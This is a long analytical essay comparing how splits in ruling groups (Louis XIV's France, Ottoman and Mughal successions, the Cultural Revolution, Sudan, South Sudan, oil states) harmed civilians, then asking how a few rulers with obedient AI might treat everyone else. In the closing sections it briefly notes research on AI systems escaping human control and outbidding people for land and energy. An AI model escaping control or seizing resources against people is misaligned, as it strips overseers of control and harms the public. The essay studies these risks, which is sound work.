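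Jeroen Duindam, in *Myths of Power* (1995), argues that Elias relied too heavily on Saint-Simon and exaggerated how far the court tamed the nobility. Much of the etiquette was older than Louis, and it bound him as well as his courtiers. Most French nobles never lived at Versailles, so the court cannot explain why they stopped rebelling. Those who did live there were often pursuing real power, because the king handed out regiments, governorships and bishoprics at court.

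William Beik's study of Languedoc, *Absolutism and Society in Seventeenth-Century France* (1985), argues that the leading people of the province gained more from cooperating with the crown than from revolt, because the crown shared tax revenue with them and protected their privileges. The three explanations can all be partly true, but Duindam's and Beik's work makes it hard to believe that court honors such as stools and candles kept the peace by themselves.

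### Who paid for the peace

If Beik is right, taxpayers paid for much of the peace. Nobles were largely exempt from the taille, so commoners funded most of the pensions the crown gave to dukes and the revenue it let provincial notables keep. The peace also spared commoners another army in their fields, and a villager near Paris who remembered the armies of 1652 might have thought that worth the taxes.

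Louis XIV spent more on war than on luxury. By the usual estimates, building Versailles cost about 80 million livres over his whole reign, less than the crown spent on war in a single year in the 1690s. To pay for an army of over 300,000 soldiers, he introduced a tax in 1695 that divided the population into 22 classes by rank and charged nobles too.

In 1689 Louis XIV's troops burned Heidelberg, Mannheim, Speyer and Worms to deny an enemy army food and shelter. A famine in France killed more than a million people in 1693 and 1694. Bad harvests caused it, but war taxes and the army's demand for grain left people less able to survive it.

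Competition for rank was one of the reasons for Louis XIV's wars. Nobles who could no longer fight each other at home wanted commands abroad, and Louis wanted glory. On his deathbed he told his heir not to imitate his taste for building and for war. Louis could settle rivalries among his courtiers, but no one had the authority to settle his own rivalries with the other kings of Europe.

Some of Louis XIV's wars had causes other than court rivalry. France was fighting Spain long before he governed, and some of his wars were partly about defensible borders. The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14), in which hundreds of thousands of soldiers died, began because a Spanish king had no children and royal families across Europe had married into his. Under hereditary rule, those marriages gave several foreign dynasties a claim to his throne.

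### Armies, rules and referees

| Case | Did the rivals have armies? | Was the next ruler clear? | Could anyone restrain the rivals? | Main harm to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India, 1657–59 | Yes | No | No | Battles and expensive grain |
| Ottoman Empire when princes governed provinces | Yes | No | Only while the sultan was strong | Wars between brothers |
| Ottoman Empire after 1617 | No, but the janissaries were armed | Increasingly | Rarely | Coups, soldiers' bonuses and some revolts |
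| France, 1648–53 | Yes | Yes | No, the king was a child | Looting, hunger and disease |
| France after 1661 | No | Yes | Yes | Taxes and foreign wars |

Whether rivals had private armies seems to have mattered most to how much subjects suffered. A clear succession rule did not protect the villages around Paris in 1648, because people who accepted Louis XIV as king still fought for power under him. Among the Ottomans, wars between brothers ended once princes lost their provinces, before the new order of succession was settled. In France, however, the nobles lost their armies at about the same time as the king grew up and became stronger, so this comparison can't show which change protected subjects.

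Succession rules made fights over the top position rarer and less likely to become civil wars. The European data support this better than any single case could.

A ruler who arbitrated between factions helped his subjects only where his interests matched theirs. Louis XIV wanted nobles who could not threaten him, and his subjects wanted nobles who would not march armies through their fields, so both gained from disarming the nobles. He had no similar reason to keep taxes low or avoid war with the Dutch.

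Five people who each controlled their own military AI would be in much the same position as Shah Jahan's sons. If they instead shared one system that needed approval from three of them, they would be closer to the later Ottoman palace, where a faction could remove a ruler in a day and most of the country would learn of it afterwards. They would have no king like Louis above them unless they appointed a ruler, who could then turn on them.

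Primogeniture might also help them less than it helped medieval kings, because it depends on rulers dying. If a king and a son 22 years younger both live to 70, the son inherits at 48 and reigns for 22 years. If medicine lets them both live to 300, the son has to wait until he is 278.

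## What splits in modern ruling groups did to civilians

Rivals in modern governments are usually colleagues rather than brothers, and their armies formally belong to the state. Some of their quarrels have still killed hundreds of thousands of people. China in the 1960s, South Sudan after 2013 and Sudan since 2023 are among the worst cases, and civilians were harmed in different ways in each.

### Mao's students and workers

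By 1966 Mao Zedong had led the Chinese Communist Party for more than twenty years, but colleagues such as Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, ran it from day to day, and Mao suspected them of undoing his policies. He turned to the public for help against them. Students began forming Red Guard groups that summer. When people warned Mao that the Red Guards were going too far, he answered that "Beijing is too civilized", as ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds* recounts.

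In 1966, one faction of Red Guards attacked local officials. According to the sociologist Andrew Walder's *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969* (2017), the faction gained strength after Mao openly supported it in October, and industrial workers joined the revolt in late November. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, lost his posts and died in custody in 1969.

*Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (Walder, 2014) draws on the published histories of 2,213 cities and counties, nearly all of China outside Tibet. Rebels seized power in just under half of these places in January 1967, and in more than three-quarters by the end of March. Walder later concluded that party officials often led the way by turning on their own superiors (Stanford News, 2019).

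Rebel factions then fought one another, most fiercely in the summer of 1967. In 1968 the army and newly formed local governments disbanded them. Walder could link 176,226 deaths to particular events.

| Who caused the deaths | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities | 130,378 | 74% |
| Rebels | 37,046 | 21% |
| Unclear | 8,802 | 5% |

Most of the people rebels killed were other rebels. The authorities killed about 3,300 people while putting the rebels down. Their campaign called Cleansing the Class Ranks accounts for 96,109 deaths, more than half of the total. They ran it mainly in 1968 and 1969, after they had restored order in most places. Officials executed some of the victims, and others killed themselves or died during interrogation. The campaign began with former rebels but spread to anyone with a suspect family background, political past or foreign connection.

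The true number of deaths was much higher. Many local histories mention killings without giving a figure, and Walder counted those as zero. He also had unpublished records for 17 places outside Guangxi province, and the published histories of those places reported on average about a quarter of the deaths. He estimates that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died nationwide, probably nearer the higher figure, and that another 20 million or more suffered persecution. His extreme upper limit of 2.42 million assumes that the whole country was as violent as Guangxi, where mass killings were unusually common.

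The 74% share is accurate only if the histories left out killings by rebels and by the authorities at about the same rate. Official accounts of the period emphasize the rebels' violence, so if the histories are biased, they probably omit more of the killings by the authorities.

The people Mao had used were in most danger once he no longer needed them. In August 1968, one rebel faction in the city of Nanning collapsed after a siege of almost three weeks. Stanford University Press' *Prologue for Civil War in Guangxi* reports that the fighting left 50,000 residents homeless and that the authorities later documented close to 1,600 deaths, though their count was incomplete.

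It is harder to say how much of the killing rivalry caused. The fight among the top leaders had destroyed the old local governments, and the ones that replaced them did most of the killing. But Chinese civilians also died in large numbers when the Communist leadership was more united. By its own count, it executed about 700,000 people in the early 1950s, and the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward killed many times more people than the Cultural Revolution did.

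### Two armies in one government

Omar al-Bashir, who ruled Sudan for thirty years, built a Darfur militia into the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 the army and the RSF removed him together. In 2021 their commanders, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo of the RSF, pushed out the civilians who had been sharing power with them.

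Burhan and Dagalo's partnership broke down over a plan to merge their forces. The army wanted the merger done within about two years, and Dagalo wanted ten. Dagalo would have had to rely on Burhan's word for his safety once his men took orders from the army, and until then Burhan had to rely on Dagalo's. They went to war in April 2023. UN News' *Sudan war leaves millions hungry and displaced as health system nears collapse* (2026) describes the conflict as a power struggle.

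Nobody knows how many people have died in Sudan's war. The health ministry had recorded about 33,000 deaths in hospitals by April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Key figures, facts on Sudan in 4th year of war* (2026). That is a minimum, because people who die under siege or while fleeing seldom reach a hospital. *Sudan*, a report by the German public broadcaster DW, gives a range of 40,000 to 250,000. Reuters' *Almost 20 million people in Sudan still face acute hunger, monitors say* refers to hundreds of thousands.

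Displacement figures are firmer. By November 2026 more than nine million people had fled to other parts of Sudan and 4.4 million were living abroad, according to European Union figures in Pan-African News Wire's *Famine in Sudan is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026). The number displaced inside the country has fallen from a peak of more than 11 million in January 2025, partly because people went home to Khartoum after the army retook it.

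The UN-backed hunger monitor IPC (2026) estimated that 19.5 million people in Sudan, 41% of the population, faced acute hunger between February and May 2026. About 135,000 were in its worst category, which means starvation and death. The total had fallen slightly from 21.2 million the previous autumn, but IPC lacked the data to analyse some areas. Aid groups were still quoting 24.6 million late in the year, but that figure dates from at least the start of 2026, so IPC's estimate is probably the better guide. Monitors have confirmed famine in two cities, El Fasher and Kadugli. Sudan already had hungry and displaced people before the war began in 2023, so the war did not cause all of this.

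Much of the harm was collateral damage. Fighting destroyed farmland, markets and roads, and more than a third of health facilities have closed. Newswav's *A look at Sudan's war by the numbers* cites the conflict monitor ACLED's count of 1,032 civilians killed by air and drone strikes in 2025.

Fighters also plundered civilians. allAfrica's *Sudan Conflict Worsening With Mass Killings and Famine, HRW Warns* summarises reports that the RSF and its allies looted homes in Khartoum, and that fighters allied with the army committed similar abuses. Soldiers who can take a family's car and food need less pay, which gives their commanders a motive to allow looting. That motive would disappear if the commanders had abundant goods or if machines replaced the soldiers.

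Some of the worst killing was deliberate and had motives other than robbery. The RSF besieged El Fasher from May 2024, captured it in October 2025 and killed large numbers of people who tried to flee. Many of its fighters come from Arab militias that had attacked non-Arab communities in Darfur for twenty years. Neither commander needed those people dead to win the war, but the war left nobody both able and willing to restrain the fighters who wanted to kill them.

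### What oil money bought in South Sudan

South Sudan offers the best evidence here that money can keep rivals at peace. The Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA) fought Sudan's government for two decades and took control of the south under a 2005 peace deal. Its leader, Salva Kiir, then faced other southern militias that together had more men and better weapons than he did.

Kiir made a deal with the main militia commander in January 2006 and used oil money to put the militias on the army's payroll (de Waal 2014, *When kleptocracy becomes insolvent*). The southern assembly doubled an ordinary soldier's pay to $150 a month, twice what soldiers in the northern army earned. The army grew from at most 40,000 fighters in 2004 to a payroll of about 240,000 in 2011, the year South Sudan became independent. At least 40,000 of the soldiers on the payroll did not exist, and commanders kept their wages.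 De Waal, who had observed southern politics for more than twenty years, thinks the deal most likely prevented a civil war.

In January 2012 South Sudan's government shut down its oil production in a dispute with Sudan, which controlled the only pipeline. It spent its reserves and borrowed heavily. In March 2013 the vice-president, Riek Machar, and two other senior figures announced that they would run for president, and President Salva Kiir could no longer afford to buy them off. He dismissed Machar and most of the cabinet in July. On 15 December soldiers in the capital began shooting at each other, and within two days the army had split.

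This supports the view that material abundance can prevent war. Many of the same armed rivals avoided a general war for almost eight years while Kiir could pay them, then fought one within two years of the shutdown.

This is only one case, though, and oil production restarted in April 2013, eight months before the war. De Waal's explanation therefore depends on the money having come back too late, or in too small amounts, to repair the damage. Bankrupt regimes also do not always collapse into war among their leaders. De Waal points out that peaceful street protests brought down Sudan's insolvent President Nimeiri in the 1980s.

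People were also killed during the peace that Kiir bought. Commanders learned that they could get a better post by rebelling. The government would attack a rebel's home area to make him settle for less, and the two sides would agree on a price after soldiers and civilians had died. They killed people to find out how strong each side was, which matches the bargaining theory of war, in which rivals fight partly because each hides its strength.

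Buying peace among commanders also deprived people outside the ruling group of public services. The government spent $350 per person, three times as much as Kenya, but made very modest progress in health and education because the army and its patrons took so much of the money. Rulers with abundant resources could pay off every commander and still fund these services.

Some of South Sudan's leaders wanted more than money. De Waal was advising the African Union's mediators when they brokered an oil agreement in January 2012. Kiir seemed ready to sign, but his chief negotiator, Pagan Amum, blocked it. Amum expected the loss of oil revenue to bring down the government in Khartoum before South Sudan's reserves ran out. He and his allies risked nearly all of the state's income for a chance at political victory, with little regard for the public.

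Amum was also one of Machar's two fellow challengers in 2013. De Waal suggests that they may have challenged Kiir because they wanted a bigger share of the money, or because they already had enough of it and wanted to pursue a political programme. If the second explanation is right, Kiir's rivals still had political ambitions after his payments had satisfied their greed.

### Counting the dead in South Sudan

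Checchi, Testa and colleagues (2018), in *Estimates of crisis-attributable mortality in South Sudan, December 2013-April 2018*, estimate that about 383,000 more people died in those years than would have without the war, out of a population of about 10 million. They attribute about 190,000 of these deaths to violence. Most of the others were presumably from disease and hunger.

The researchers used 210 local household surveys to work out how death rates varied with fighting, displacement, food prices and other conditions. They then estimated how many people died in every county and month and how many would have died without the war, and took the difference.

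The researchers warn that their published margins of error are unrealistically narrow. Other methods gave totals between 279,300 and 417,400 deaths. If the population figures they relied on were badly wrong, the total could be as low as 183,800 or as high as 580,700. They think their main estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because families seem to have left many deaths of small children unreported. The estimate also excludes refugees who died abroad.

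The estimate does not separate civilians from fighters. In the few surveys that recorded the age and sex of people who died by violence, women and children made up a little under a fifth of those deaths. Most of the rest were men, and nobody knows how many were armed.

*Understanding the Roots of Conflict in South Sudan*, an interview from about 2016 (Noel and de Waal), estimates that the war had killed 50,000 people by then. The later study suggests that this was far too low, which is a reason to take the higher estimates for Sudan seriously.

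A settlement that leaves both rivals with their armies can fail and do great harm to other people. In South Sudan, Kiir and Machar agreed to share power again in August 2015, but the agreement collapsed the following July, when their troops fought in the capital. The Congressional Research Service's *South Sudan's Civil War* notes that deaths peaked in the years after the 2015 deal.

### The coup–civil war trap

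Kiir must have known that Machar might fight back, since Machar had led a breakaway faction of the SPLA in 1991. In *The Enemy Within*, the political scientist Philip Roessler (2011) suggests why rulers dismiss such rivals anyway. Rivals inside the government can stage a coup because they are close to the palace, the guards and the radio station. Dismissing them makes a coup much harder, but they can then go home, raise troops and start a civil war. Roessler calls this dilemma the *coup–civil war trap*.

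Rivalry inside a ruling coalition starts with a commitment problem. According to a summary of Roessler's 2016 book by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, no member of the coalition can convincingly promise not to seize power, so each builds a personal following in the security forces. These followings make the other members more afraid.

Roessler tested the argument on sub-Saharan Africa by combining existing data on which ethnic groups held power with new data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions. He found that excluding a group from power lowered the risk of a coup but raised the risk of a civil war. Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the first three years after a purge, those former allies and members of their ethnic groups were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they had been at the top of the regime.

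That figure is relative. If such a group had a 0.5% chance of rebelling in a given year while it shared power, its chance after a purge would be 8%. Purges may not cause all of the increase, because rulers tend to purge people they already suspect of plotting, some of whom would have rebelled anyway.

Congo is one of Roessler's main cases. In July 1998 President Laurent Kabila ordered home the Rwandan troops who had helped him take power the year before. Within days their allies in his army rebelled, and the war that followed lasted until 2003.

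A ruler might choose the option that is worse for the public because it gives him a better chance of keeping power. Suppose a coup always removes him and kills 100 people, while a civil war removes him a third of the time and kills 100,000.

| | Chance of a coup | Chance of civil war | Chance he loses power | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his rival in government | 10% | 1% | 10.3% | about 1,000 |
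| Expels his rival | 3% | 5% | 4.7% | about 5,000 |

By expelling his rival, he more than halves the danger to himself and makes the danger to everyone else five times greater.

A ruler can also guard against coups by creating separate forces to balance the army, as Bashir did with the RSF. Jonathan Powell (not the Powell who wrote about commitment problems) studied this practice in Africa in *Trading coups for civil war* (2014). He found that states with more of these forces faced a significantly higher risk of civil conflict. He argues that rulers who fear coups weaken their own armies, which then struggle to contain rebels. In Sudan, the RSF itself went to war with the army.

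Rulers sometimes share power with their rivals instead of expelling them. According to *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, a review of the 2016 book, this is more likely where both the government and its challengers are strong. Under power-sharing, rebellion is less likely but a coup is more likely. This is usually safer for civilians, unless the coup itself starts a war.

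### The splits that ended quietly

Researchers have studied these wars closely because they were so terrible. Nobody carries out household surveys when a split ends quietly with a minister's retirement, but a fair estimate of what splits do to civilians has to include those cases.

Only about a third of the leadership changes that Gehlbach and colleagues describe involved overt violence, and overt violence can mean just a few shots, so the share that killed many civilians at the time must be smaller. In 1987, Tunisia's prime minister, Ben Ali, had doctors declare the elderly president unfit to govern and took his place without a fight.

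In China in October 1976, ten years after the Cultural Revolution began and less than a month after Mao died, his successor had Mao's widow and three of her allies arrested in a single evening. No fighting followed, even though the four had armed supporters in Shanghai. The rivals of 1976 disagreed about as deeply as those of 1966, but this time the winners used a small guard unit and never called for a public uprising.

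A coup that kills few people on the day can lead to many deaths afterward. Bashir's removal in April 2019 caused little bloodshed, but less than two months later security forces killed more than 100 protesters in Khartoum. In Indonesia in 1965, a group of officers killed six generals in a failed attempt to seize control. The army blamed the Communist Party, and over the following months soldiers and civilian gangs killed between 400,000 and 800,000 people, by the estimates Walder cites. That was about 4 to 8 people per 1,000, compared with about 2 per 1,000 in the Cultural Revolution.

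Rare disasters like these dominate the average death toll. If 99 out of 100 splits each killed 50 people and the other killed 400,000, the average would be about 4,000 deaths per split, even though most civilians would barely notice a split.

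## Whether rivals armed with AI would still need the population

Mao needed students to attack officials, Kiir needed commanders who could bring their men, and Burhan and Dagalo each needed soldiers. Rivals with obedient AI might need none of these people. They would then have less use for people outside the coalition as fighters, but also less reason to keep them safe or give them anything.

### What rulers have needed from people

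Rulers have depended on people for labour, taxes, soldiers, information and consent. Labour is the largest of these. About 60% of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their roles. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to jobs that needed more thought, but AI may leave them no other jobs to move to. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) adds that people could become less productive even before AI overtakes them, because they would have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon match.

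Taxes might be harder to replace. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models the European Union, notes that deficits grow as workers' share of income shrinks, because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Suppose a government takes 40% of wages and 20% of profits. If wages fall from 60% to 50% of national income and profits make up the rest, its revenue falls from 32% to 30% of national income. Ordinary company taxes may not fill the gap. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which looks at Britain, the lasting profit goes to the owners of AI software as licence fees, which firms deduct before they pay tax. A ruling coalition that owned the AI would receive those fees itself, so it would not have this problem.

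An army of obedient machines would not overthrow the government or refuse its orders, as human soldiers can. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government that relies on human soldiers has to avoid doing too much harm to the people those soldiers come from, a restraint that machines would remove. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack on such an army can give the attacker control of it. A president who wanted a general's troops on his side might then need only to hack their software, rather than promise them something as he would with human soldiers.

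AI could also replace most informers and inspectors, since it can read more messages and watch more cameras than any secret police could. It might be worse at finding out what people privately want, but a ruler who doesn't need their cooperation has less reason to find out.

Consent matters because even harsh governments rely on most people obeying most rules without being forced. AI could make disobedience easier to catch, or persuade people to obey. But it could not fully replace consent for a ruler who wants to be loved, since love he has programmed or compelled may not satisfy him.

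In late 2026, governments still depend on people for all five, and economists are modelling full replacement as a possible future. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) distinguishes three stages: AI as a tool in people's hands, full automation of some essential tasks, and full automation of them all. The November model of the European Union assumes that automating a task at first saves a fifth of its cost, which is far from making workers worthless. But *Redistributive Policies* also cites an estimate that the computing power devoted to the most advanced AI doubles every six months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years.

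### Why lost usefulness could mean lost leverage

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. The first is that people make money for them, as subjects did for Olson's stationary bandit. A company short of programmers, for example, offers them free meals. The second is that people can threaten a government's or company's hold on power.

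Drago and Laine compare AI to oil in a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes and so has less reason to educate its citizens. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil because it keeps improving, does not run out, and can replace the soldiers and officials whom an oil state still has to hire. They argue that the government would have no economic reason to pay for human teachers even if every parent wanted one.

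Workers can lose their leverage over a government well before AI replaces all of them. Suppose a general strike would cost the government 100 and meeting the strikers' demands would cost 30, so the government gives in. If AI can do 80% of the work, the strike would cost only 20, and the government can refuse even though it still employs a fifth of the workers.

People might not notice the change at first, because their wages can rise while their leverage falls. In the European model, automation raises wages but shrinks workers' share of income. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages grow for a time and then collapse before automation is complete.

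They also explain why government payments would not restore the balance. A state funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to keep working. If they lived on government payments instead, they would depend on the state, which could use that dependence against them, for example by stopping payments to residents of a city where people protest.

Part of their paper concerns AI systems that escape human control, which obedient AI by definition would not do, but the argument about leverage doesn't depend on that part. It does assume that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, finds this assumption in all of them. If progress stopped when AI could do everything except repair power stations, the repair crews would have enormous leverage, which they might use for everyone's benefit or only for their own.

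### Two reasons outsiders might do well anyway

One reply is that 1% of output would be enough for everyone outside the coalition, so the rulers would need only a slight concern for others. Even less may be enough, since paying eight billion people $10,000 a year each would take less than 0.1% of an economy a thousand times larger than today's.

If each ruler can spend her own wealth freely, one generous ruler is enough to support everyone outside the coalition. Suppose each of the five rulers independently has a 30% chance of being that generous. The chance that at least one of them is that generous is 83%. If spending requires three approvals, at least three of them have to be that generous, and the chance of that is only 16%. So outsiders would be more likely to get help if the rulers had separate fortunes. But the rulers could also use separate fortunes to pay for private armies, which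 did much of the harm to subjects in past rivalries.

A rich ruler can easily afford to give outsiders material goods, but giving them a say in government, such as a vote that could remove him, threatens his power as much as it would if he were poor. Outsiders could therefore live very well and still have no way to ensure that the next ruler keeps supporting them.

The other reply is that democratic institutions may survive. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. 80,000 Hours thinks voters, journalists and campaign groups would fight hard to keep their power if they could tell what was happening. But it also warns that AI could change a country so quickly that elections held every few years would have little influence.

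*Is Democracy a Fad* (2021) gives a historical reason to doubt that democracy would last if rulers no longer needed the population. Some small ancient states, such as those in Greece, were fairly democratic, but they tended to become less so as they expanded or fell under the influence of larger ones. Widespread democracy is recent and developed when states needed educated workers and mass armies, so its success so far doesn't show whether it would last without that need. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives, but expect the incentives to matter more in the long run.

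If democracy holds, it helps outsiders mainly by preventing five people from gaining so much power. It does less to help people who already live under such a coalition.

### Countries that live on oil

Rentier states are a partial test, because their rulers need the population less than most governments do. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one, is the most encouraging case. Its national fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. But Drago and Laine cite the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who finds it hard to say how far countries without Norway's honest officials and working courts could follow its example. Oil also provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the government still needs Norwegians to work and pay tax.

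Norway is a single case, and political scientists still disagree about how far oil itself causes dictatorship. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine contrast Norway with Congo, but one commenter objects that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a closer match. Both were very poor in 1970, had autocrats who took power in the 1970s and ruled for over forty years, and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

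| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept most of the oil money. The government could have paid for far better public health, as Oman's did, but chose not to. This is some evidence against the view that rulers will be generous once they can afford it. However, good clinics would have cost Obiang's circle a noticeable amount, which they would not under material abundance.

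Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that Oman's rulers provided welfare because they feared rebellion. Left-wing rebels fought the sultan in the southern region of Dhofar in the 1960s and 1970s, and he used welfare to win people over. To test the idea worldwide, Eibl and Hertog compared how welfare developed in countries that faced such subversion and in similar countries that did not. If they are right, Omanis got clinics because they could rebel, and their value as workers mattered little.

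Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against rulers with AI. Surveillance could expose a rebellion early, and cheap drones could defeat it. A ruler who had made concessions out of fear could withdraw them once he felt safe.

The size of a concession may matter too. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) finds that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevent conflict best. Rulers with abundance could easily afford large payments, so fear of rebellion would be a good reason to be generous while rebellion was still possible.

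### How Gulf families share power

The Gulf monarchies also show how rich rivals can settle their disputes. In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that the ruling families of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and their neighbours lasted because they divided the important ministries among relatives. A prince who lost the contest for the throne might get the army or the interior ministry, which gave him a strong interest in keeping the family in power. The kings of Egypt, Iraq and Libya gave their relatives few such posts, and army officers overthrew all three between 1952 and 1969.

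These families have removed rulers without wars. Senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in 1964, and in 1995 the son of Qatar's emir took the throne while his father was abroad. The families settled their rivalries with posts that carried real power, which supports the view that very rich rivals have to offer each other something scarcer than money. The arrangement can still break down, as it did in Saudi Arabia when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman took over most of the posts that different branches of the family had held, and had several princes arrested in 2017.

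The five could divide ministries in the same way, but only if each ministry controlled something. A defence minister would have little power beyond the title if one of the executives ran the system that controlled all the weapons.

In the Gulf, people outside the ruling coalition have fared very differently depending on their citizenship. Citizens get public jobs, schools and health care. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. Many are poorly paid, and for decades the law tied their right to stay to a single employer, although some governments have loosened these rules.

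This complicates the argument that people are treated well when they are useful. The migrants are far more useful as workers than the citizens, but a government can deport a builder and recruit another within weeks. Work gives people leverage only if they can withhold it and rulers can't easily replace them. AI could therefore weaken all workers through the threat of replacement, even if some remained useful.

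### What oil rulers still need

Even the least dependent oil state needs people. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse* notes that a ruler can hire foreign contractors to extract the oil and use the proceeds to pay security forces. But the contractors can leave and the guards can change sides. The ruler also needs foreign customers, and often a foreign protector. British officers and Iranian troops helped Oman's sultan defeat the Dhofar rebels, and an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruling family in 1991 after Iraq drove it out.

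Rulers with machines that built, repaired and defended one another would need no contractors, customers or protectors. They would therefore probably need other people even less than the rulers of oil states do. Generosity would also cost them less, because their wealth would not run short as oil money does. The first difference would be bad for outsiders and the second good, and no existing country shows which would matter more.

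Carvalho suggests a grimmer comparison, with indigenous societies under colonialism. In much of North America and Australia, settlers wanted the land more than the labour of the people living on it, and drove many of them off or killed them. He presents a similar outcome under AI as an unlikely extreme. This comparison is closer than the one with oil in one respect, because the settlers often had no use for the people they displaced. But the settlers were competing for farmland they needed to make a living, whereas the five could live well without taking anyone's land.

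### While rulers still need some people

Full automation would not arrive everywhere at once, and much would depend on which people AI replaced first.

| | Rulers still need human soldiers | AI does the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers still need human workers** | Strikes and mutinies both threaten them | Workers can strike, but rulers can force them back to work |
| **AI does the work** | Soldiers and crowds can demand a share of the wealth | Outsiders depend on the rulers' goodwill |

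The top right cell may be the worst for workers, because the rulers would want their labour and have little to fear from them. The bottom left most resembles the Gulf monarchies as their citizens experience them. In either case, outsiders would keep one kind of leverage, and a coalition member losing to her colleagues could still turn to outsiders for help. The claim that rivalry protects outsiders is most plausible at this stage, for the same reasons that some nineteenth-century elites extended the vote.

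But while a politician who wanted workers' support in 1867 had to offer them something, a rival with very persuasive AI might win a crowd over just by sending each person a different message. 80,000 Hours thinks such campaigns are possible, but says nobody yet knows how well they would work. If they worked well, outsiders would be easy to recruit, and their recruiters would have little reason to keep them alive.

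The approach of full automation would also create a commitment problem. Soldiers who know that machines will replace them next year have more bargaining power now than they ever will again. Their general can promise them pensions and a share in government, but he will no longer need to keep his word once the machines arrive. Some soldiers might therefore prefer to mutiny while they can, and the general has a reason to hide his plans from them.

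Soldiers and workers could ask for a share of the machines and the codes to run them, which would be harder to take back than a promise and would remain useful after their own labour had lost its value. A share that existed only on paper would depend on courts, which would need someone to enforce their rulings.

Rivals would have reasons to replace people with machines quickly. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that keep people in important roles to fall behind those that replace them, and the same pressure could apply within the coalition. If the general keeps human officers who might refuse to attack the president, and the president has machines that will attack when told to, the general's restraint could get him killed.

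### Once AI does all the work and fighting

If a few hundred machines could defeat any number of armed miners, the general would gain nothing by arming the miners. He could still use them as hostages against a colleague who cared about them, and their votes would still count if the rivals agreed to let the public choose a winner. But rivals would have no reason to recruit outsiders in large numbers, as they once recruited Chinese students and Sudanese militiamen. This would remove one of the main ways that past rivalries killed people.

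Outsiders could still be a resource, because AI cannot replace people whom a rival wants for their own sake. The president who wants to spread the old religion needs believers, and he may not accept machines as a congregation. A vain executive may want a larger audience than her rival has. Two rulers who wanted residents for their cities would have to offer them a pleasant life if people could move between the cities, but would compete by capturing people if they could not leave. Anyone who wanted only an audience might be content with a few thousand people and have no interest in the rest.

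The danger of collateral damage would remain, and in some ways it would grow. Suppose the general wants to take the valley from one of the executives. A careful attack would use 10 units of his resources. A bombardment would use only 2 but kill the miners, whose future work is worth 50 units to whoever holds the valley. While he needs the miners, he attacks carefully. Once machines do the mining, bombardment saves him 8 units.

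A ruler with abundance would barely notice that difference, so even a slight concern for the miners should lead him to spare them. Wealth helps less if a careful attack is slower or riskier. If attacking carefully lowers his chance of winning from 70% to 60%, and losing means death, few people in his position would care about the miners enough to accept the ten-point higher risk of dying.

In some wars, civilians became targets because they were useful. British bombers attacked German cities in the Second World War partly to break the morale of industrial workers. Rivals who fought with machines would not have this reason to attack housing, and might aim at data centres and power stations instead. People who lived far from such sites might be safer than city dwellers were in the 1940s.

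Rivals who no longer needed the population might still want the land and resources it uses. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Obedient systems would do this only if their owners wanted it, and rulers at peace could leave ordinary people plenty of room. Rivals in an arms race might not, because each would want whatever land and electricity the others might use against him. Tom Reed, a podcast host, similarly argues that a country without economic leverage could do very little if a dominant power wanted its land or a site for a military base.

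Outsiders would also depend on AI for things they once did themselves. If the president disabled the executive's systems, he might shut down the farms, water pumps and hospitals that ran on them. Today a hospital that loses its computers can go back to paper records because its nurses remember how to work without them, but after fifty years of full automation it might have no nurses.
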